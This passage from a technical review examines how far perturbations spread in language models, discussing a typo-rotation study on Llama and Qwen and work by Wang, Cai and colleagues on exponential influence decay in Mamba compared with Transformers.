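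At the typo, the activation rotated by 43° to 56° on average, while its norm hardly changed. In Llama, the rotation fell below 15% of its initial size within about 10 tokens at all four depths tested, then declined slowly. The deepest layers tested in the other two models gave a similar result, but in some middle layers of Qwen the rotation temporarily grew again.

The severity of the edit made little difference to this pattern. In Llama, replacing a question mark with a full stop rotated the activation by 24.7° and replacing it with a slash rotated it by 59.9°, but relative to their starting sizes, the two effects faded along nearly the same curve. This rough dose-response test suggests that a locality score for typos wouldn't depend much on how bad the typo is.

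But the 15% compares the change at one position with the change at another. It is not a share of the total change, most of which can lie in a long tail even when the early decline is steep. Suppose the change is 1 at the typo, averages 0.4 over the next nine tokens and stays at 0.1 for 200 tokens after that. The first ten tokens then account for 4.6 of a total of 24.6, a locality score of .19. That is about four times the baseline of 10/210 = .048, yet over 80% of the change lies outside the ten-token region.

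Defining a region by token distance works when neighbouring words belong to the same phrase, as they often do. It fails when related words are far apart, such as a pronoun and the name it refers to, or an instruction at the start of a prompt and the text it applies to. The region is also one-sided because each token in these models can attend only to earlier ones. A typo therefore can't affect anything before it, whereas any cell in HRM or TRM can affect any other.

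The typos David and colleagues chose also leave the meaning intact, so the difference is of little use to the models in later processing. When one prompt asked for the capital of "Crance", Llama replied that the user probably meant France and answered correctly. Changing "France" to "Spain" would alter the answer, and the effect might well spread further, so the study's results for small spelling errors don't show how far information about a word can spread.

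Finally, a typo changes the input rather than an inner activation. It alters the row at that position in every layer, so each attention layer can pass the difference on again, and the experiment doesn't show which layer did so. The advantage is that the model computes the altered row from text a person could have typed, which isn't true of a row with added noise.

### Influence decay in Mamba and Transformers

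The network's design can also limit how far influence reaches. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) studied networks that process a sequence one token at a time and keep a running memory, of which Mamba is the best known. At each step, the network multiplies every number in its memory by a factor between 0 and 1, then adds a term that depends on the new token.

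They measured the influence of an earlier input x[s] on a later output y[t] by the derivative, and proved a limit for a single layer:

|∂y[t] / ∂x[s]| ≤ C × A^(t − s)

Here A is the largest of the multiplying factors, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the distance t − s. If A is 0.9, the limit falls to 35% of C after 10 tokens and 0.5% after 50. If A is 0.99, the limit is still 61% of C after 50 tokens. The formula therefore guarantees a rapid decline only when all the factors are well below 1.

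In practice, Mamba's influence did decline roughly exponentially with distance, both before and during training, so the decline can't come only from patterns in the text. Wang, Cai and colleagues then compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of Transformer language models, at about 150 million and 1.4 billion parameters. In Pythia, tokens at the beginning and end of the text strongly influenced the last token, and those in the middle influenced it less. In Mamba, the influence was concentrated in the nearest tokens, and within the last 128 tokens it fell off exponentially faster than in Pythia.

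These derivatives look back from one output to its sources, whereas the typo study looks forward from one source. Wang, Cai and colleagues also tested large disturbances. They trained small networks to classify pictures presented as sequences of 1,024 pixels, with the answer read at the end, and replaced 32 pixels with Gaussian noise. The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points:

| Network | Accuracy without noise | First 32 pixels | Middle 32 pixels | Last 32 pixels |
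| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mamba | 67.4% | 1.6 | 15.9 | 54.8 |
| RWKV | 47.4% | 0.8 | 6.9 | 32.4 |
| H3 | 65.4% | 0.0 | 5.1 | 8.5 |
| Transformer | 58.0% | 13.3 | 8.2 | 4.5 |

Mamba, RWKV and H3 keep a running memory, and in all three, noise did more harm the closer it was to the end of the input. For Mamba, noise in the last 32 pixels reduced accuracy almost to the 10% expected from guessing. In the Transformer, noise did more harm the closer it was to the start. H3 lost far less accuracy than Mamba, so a running memory doesn't by itself determine how strong the effect is.

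Mamba is also evidence against the idea that repetition causes wider influence. It applies the same kind of update at every token, but within a layer each update tends to weaken the effect of earlier tokens. Whether repeated updates spread a change or shrink it depends on the update.

Mamba favours nearby tokens even before training, so a high locality score for it would be weak evidence of what it has learned. The same could be true of MTU3D, whose architecture has a clear spatial bias, according to Miyanishi and Morimura. Running the corruption test on an untrained copy would show how much of the .479 comes from the architecture, but they report no such control for MTU3D or the puzzle solvers.
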